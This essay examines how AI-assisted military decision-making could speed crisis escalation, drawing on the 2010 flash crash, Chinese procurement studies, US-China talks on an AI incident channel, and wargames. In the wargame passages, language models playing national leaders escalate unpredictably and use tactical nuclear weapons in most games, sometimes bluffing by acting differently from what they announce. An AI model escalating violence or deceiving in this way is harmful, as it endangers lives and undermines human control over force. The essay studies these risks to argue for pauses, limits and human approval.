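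Only the first reading was wrong. South's launchers are loaded after minute 10, and North's software reports them correctly. The analyst's finding removes the original reason for launching the fighters, but by then each side has better reasons to be afraid. Testing either system on its own would reveal at most one misclassified radar signal.

How far the exchange goes depends on how quickly the two sides respond compared with how long the analyst needs to correct the error. If each side took an hour to respond, the analyst would finish before anyone moved. If the sides still responded quickly but software helped the analyst find the error in eight minutes, the exchange would end after North launched its fighters.

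How far an exchange escalates also depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose each move is g times as forceful as the one before it, so the nth move is gⁿ times the size of the event that started the exchange. At g = 1.5, the fifth move is about 7.6 times the size of that event. At g = 0.8, it is about a third the size, and the exchange dies out however fast the two sides act. Real moves do not fit on a single scale of force, but the model shows why speed makes small margins dangerous. Two cautious staffs that each respond with 10 per cent more force than they face will do little harm in three or four moves, but after 20 moves they will have reached nearly seven times the original level.

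### The flash crash of 2010

The standard analogy is the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. The two American market regulators published a joint account that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

According to the regulators, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about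 200 to their holdings.

Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Individual shares took longer to settle, and some traded at a cent or at $100,000. The regulators soon introduced five-minute pauses for any large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

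The causes of the crash are still in dispute. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. The crash is still good evidence that automated systems can respond to each other in ways none of their owners wanted, and that a very short interruption can help.

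Military writers would most like to copy the halt, but it is the part that transfers least well to war. The exchange could stop everyone at once because it ran the market. Nobody has that power over two armed forces, and if one side stops alone, the other can attack it. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Finally, a market recovers after a pause because low prices attract buyers once people have time to look, and loaded launchers have no similar stabilizing effect.

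The analogy also exaggerates the speed of most military forces. Traders' computers responded in thousandths of a second, but ships and aircraft need minutes or hours to move. The analogy fits best in cyber operations and electronic warfare, where one program can respond to another almost at once.

### Why each side delegates more

If both governments would be safer with people approving each move, they might be expected to keep them. The difficulty is that each has to guess what the other will do. Suppose a government ranks the possible outcomes like this, with a higher number for a better result:

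| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival delegates to machines |
|---|---|---|
| We keep human approval | 4 | 0 |
| We delegate to machines | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both to keep approval, and the worst is to be the only one that does. If the government thinks its rival will keep approval with probability q, it expects 4q from keeping approval and 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, from delegating. Keeping approval is better only if q is above two-thirds, so the government will delegate if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. The rival reasons in the same way and also delegates.

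If delegating alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the government would delegate no matter what it expected its rival to do, and reassurance would be useless. Whether reassurance can work therefore depends on how much a force gains by being the only one to act at machine speed. That gain may be large in cyber operations, but it is probably much smaller when ships or bridging units have to travel. For that kind of operation, the table above is more realistic, and each side can gain by convincing the other that people are still in charge.

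Convincing the other side is hard, however. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer approves each launch or only watches a screen. A force could also promise to keep human approval, then remove it by changing its settings on the first day of a war. And when people argue for faster delegation at home, its advocates abroad can use their arguments as evidence. Lacey writes that any country with people in the loop will lose, and a Chinese officer can cite him as a sign of where American forces are heading, much as Tadross and Jonker cite China.

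### What Chinese documents say about decision support

Chinese officers were writing about this before current language models existed. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a Center for a New American Security study of Chinese military writing, describes how some expected a battlefield "singularity" after which human thinking could no longer keep pace with combat. They drew partly on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, because its success suggested that a machine might handle both strategy and calculation.

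Procurement records give a better idea of what the Chinese military is trying to buy. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined more than 66,000 equipment contracts from eight months of 2020 and found 343 related to AI. Command and control was one of seven main uses, which also included autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance and equipment maintenance. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) looked at thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and found the military seeking AI for many purposes, including helping commanders make faster decisions.

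The Chinese military wants this software partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, as War on the Rocks noted in discussing the procurement documents. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The military may therefore most want the software in headquarters whose officers are least able to check its output.

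Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, found that some Chinese experts doubted their forces had the data, sensors and networks to use AI well, and worried that untrustworthy systems could cause escalation. Nevertheless, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to act faster than its adversaries by using AI to speed up its decisions.

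These studies miss the most sensitive contracts, which are secret. A request for software is also weak evidence that the software works or that anyone uses it, and a journal article may be one officer's opinion. The studies show that China is interested in faster decisions and has spent money on them, but they don't show how much decision-making it has delegated to machines, which an American planner working through the table above would need to know.

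### Games with thinking machines

No public record describes a crisis in which both sides planned with current AI, so most of the evidence comes from games. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia, in which the United States and its allies faced China. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they made that choice partly to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

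That is the mechanism in the strait example, with an added complication. If a government can look determined by switching to a more autonomous setting, it may delegate more just when mistakes are most dangerous. But RAND ran only one game, and its machines existed only on paper. The game is good evidence that experienced people find such a crisis plausible, but not of how often one would occur.

Researchers began putting language models into crisis games a few years later. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created eight imaginary countries and had copies of the same model lead all of them. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from sending a message to a nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4, in three scenarios, one of which began without a conflict. All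 five models escalated to some extent, often by building up arms, in ways that were hard to predict. The most violent choices came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which armed forces would be unlikely to buy.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results could not show whether people would have been calmer. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They recruited 214 people with national security experience and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a large group of Chinese militia boats confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts.

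In the first move, the teams set rules for a new AI weapon. By the second, the president had used it against or without their advice, and it had gone wrong and killed members of the Chinese militia. The teams then had to plan what to do next. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately. Each simulated whole teams of six, in 80 games per set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The models were not always more aggressive where they differed from people, since all three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to use the AI weapon more often than people did, but only to pick targets automatically. After the accident, all three models chose to increase defence production more often than people did.

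The instructions affected the models' choices considerably. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon. A commander who gives a planning tool a sensible list of priorities may therefore make its advice more escalatory, even when the list includes avoiding escalation.

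Lamparth and colleagues also gave the simulated players different personalities, but even teams of pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the results. The simulated discussions were also implausibly polite. So a staff could not safely use these models to learn how a cautious or reckless opponent would behave. Telling the human expert teams that the AI weapon was more or less accurate had no significant effect on their choices either. This is worrying because it suggests that keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee that they will take a machine's reliability into account.

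All these models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested models that were current at the start of 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so the models could bluff. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or gave in to its opponent.

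The scenarios gave the models strong reasons to fight. In one, the opponent is trying to overthrow the government, whose leaders face prison or execution if they lose. The briefing says the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that in the face of annihilation "all options must be considered". A human player might well have escalated after reading that, and Payne had no human comparison group. The 95 per cent is a result for these models in these crises, not an estimate of how likely an AI adviser is to recommend a nuclear attack.

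GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them, but in games with a fixed last turn it escalated sharply as the end approached and won most of them. Headquarters work is also full of deadlines, so anyone testing a planning tool should vary the time limits. Offering models peaceful ways to succeed would also help. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation.

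### From a model playing president to a tool advising a staff

None of these games tested a planning tool under human command. The models played whole governments or teams of advisers, while a tool such as Thunderforge is supposed to give a staff options and analysis, all of which the staff can reject.

A model's tendencies could still influence the staff through the options it lists. Suppose a tool lists five responses to South's loaded launchers, and four of them are attacks. A commander who would never let the software decide may still pick an attack, because the list makes attacking look like the normal response. Automation bias would add to the effect. The games are a reason to look for this problem, but they cannot measure it.

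They also do not measure speed. A turn has no fixed length, and a model can take as long on the last of 20 turns as on the first. To test whether fast cycles cause escalation, researchers would have to keep the players and the crisis the same and change only the response times and the delay before someone corrects a false report. They could give half of the human teams a planning tool and count how many teams in each group escalate before the correction arrives. A staff college could run this experiment with ordinary software and a few dozen officers.

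### The case that speed can calm a crisis

The 1914 crisis suggests that slow staffs can also make a war worse. On 1 August, after a misleading telegram from London, the German emperor briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year of work and changing it would turn the army into a disorganised crowd. The head of the railway section later insisted that his staff could have done it. If he was right, a better planning system might have given the emperor the option that Moltke had ruled out.

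Within hours the telegram proved to be a misunderstanding, so a faster plan might only have sent the army the wrong way. But the general argument is sound. A government with several workable plans is less likely to carry out a bad one because it has nothing else ready. It can also use the time it saves to wait for better information, as with the counter-attack at the river.

Better information can also end an alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Fighters took off. Officers could check the warning satellites and radars directly, so within minutes they found that there were no missiles and stood the forces down. The Soviet Union did not respond in those minutes, but a fast automated system on its side might have.

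These cases support investing in faster checking as well as faster action. In the strait, cutting North's correction time from 25 minutes to eight prevents four of the five moves, while cutting its response time prevents none. A defence ministry that buys only faster planning tools shortens response time but not correction time, so more moves can happen before an error is corrected. The same kind of software could also help with checking, for example by comparing a radar signal with old recordings.

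### Limits and pauses

The simplest remedy is to restrict what software may start without approval. The limit should depend on how a move will look to the other side as well as on how much damage it does. Jamming a foreign radar, for example, injures nobody but gives an opponent more to react to than retiming a tanker flight over friendly territory. Shooting down an incoming missile may have to stay automatic because there is no time to ask for approval.

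Rivals have agreed on rules of this sort before. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea barred American and Soviet ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships. The agreement banned some of the moves most likely to start a chain of responses, without limiting the size of either navy or requiring the two sides to trust each other. Each captain could see whether the other complied. Compliance with a rule about software would be harder to observe, but a rule about what the software may cause ships to do would work in much the same way.

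Either side could also slow the exchange with a mandatory pause, since the exchange needs both of them. If North waited 20 minutes for approval before each move, its fighters would take off at minute 24, one minute before the analyst's report, and South would have done nothing yet. If only South waited, North's fighters would take off at minute 4, but South would not load its launchers until minute 30. This weakens the argument that human approval is useless unless the rival requires it too.

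The side that pauses takes a risk. If South really were about to fire, North would have lost 20 minutes, and its ships might still be in harbour. A pause is easier to accept for moves that threaten the other side than for those that protect one's own forces, such as moving ships apart. Commanders can also use the pause to prepare and finish planning, so that only the visible action waits for approval. But an opponent may see some of these preparations and respond to them.

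### Hotlines and the US-China channel

A hotline can shorten the correction time by letting one side ask what the other is doing. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had taken nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's most important messages. In the strait, North could ask about the radar at minute 1 and might have the answer by minute 5.

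A hotline helps only if someone answers and the caller believes what they say. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Even if South answered, it would say it was only testing a radar whether or not it was planning an attack. A hotline is most helpful when the answer comes with something the other side can check, such as a second, announced test.

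The United States and China have been trying to arrange a channel for AI emergencies since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that their first attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, disappointed the Americans. The Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought China saw any proposed limit as a trap. The two countries still agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

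President Trump's administration at first showed little interest in continuing. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. At their September summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, likewise gives the two commitments without details of how the channel would operate.

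Experts expect the planned US-China AI incident channel to handle mostly non-military incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might not cover a warship that moved because of a misread radar signal, but it could keep a government from mistaking an accident like the hospital shutdown for the start of an attack.

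Triolo also says that for the channel to work, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, agree with the other government on which ones to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Neither had publicly settled this by mid-November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), that there was no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was still describing it as something to establish before he left for the next summit, in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

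Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a larger result, an agreement by both sides that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. It says Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and it mentions no military commitment.

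VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Even if both governments keep to Bessent's wording, the understanding does not address most of the problem in the strait, because none of the five moves there is a major military operation. A person who approves the start of an operation also need not approve the hundreds of automated moves that follow.

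It would be unfair to expect much more after two months. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thought talking could help each side understand the risks. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on the 27th, apparently of November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. A useful next step would be for the two countries to send each other practice alerts at unannounced hours and time the replies, which would not require either to reveal anything about its models or forces.
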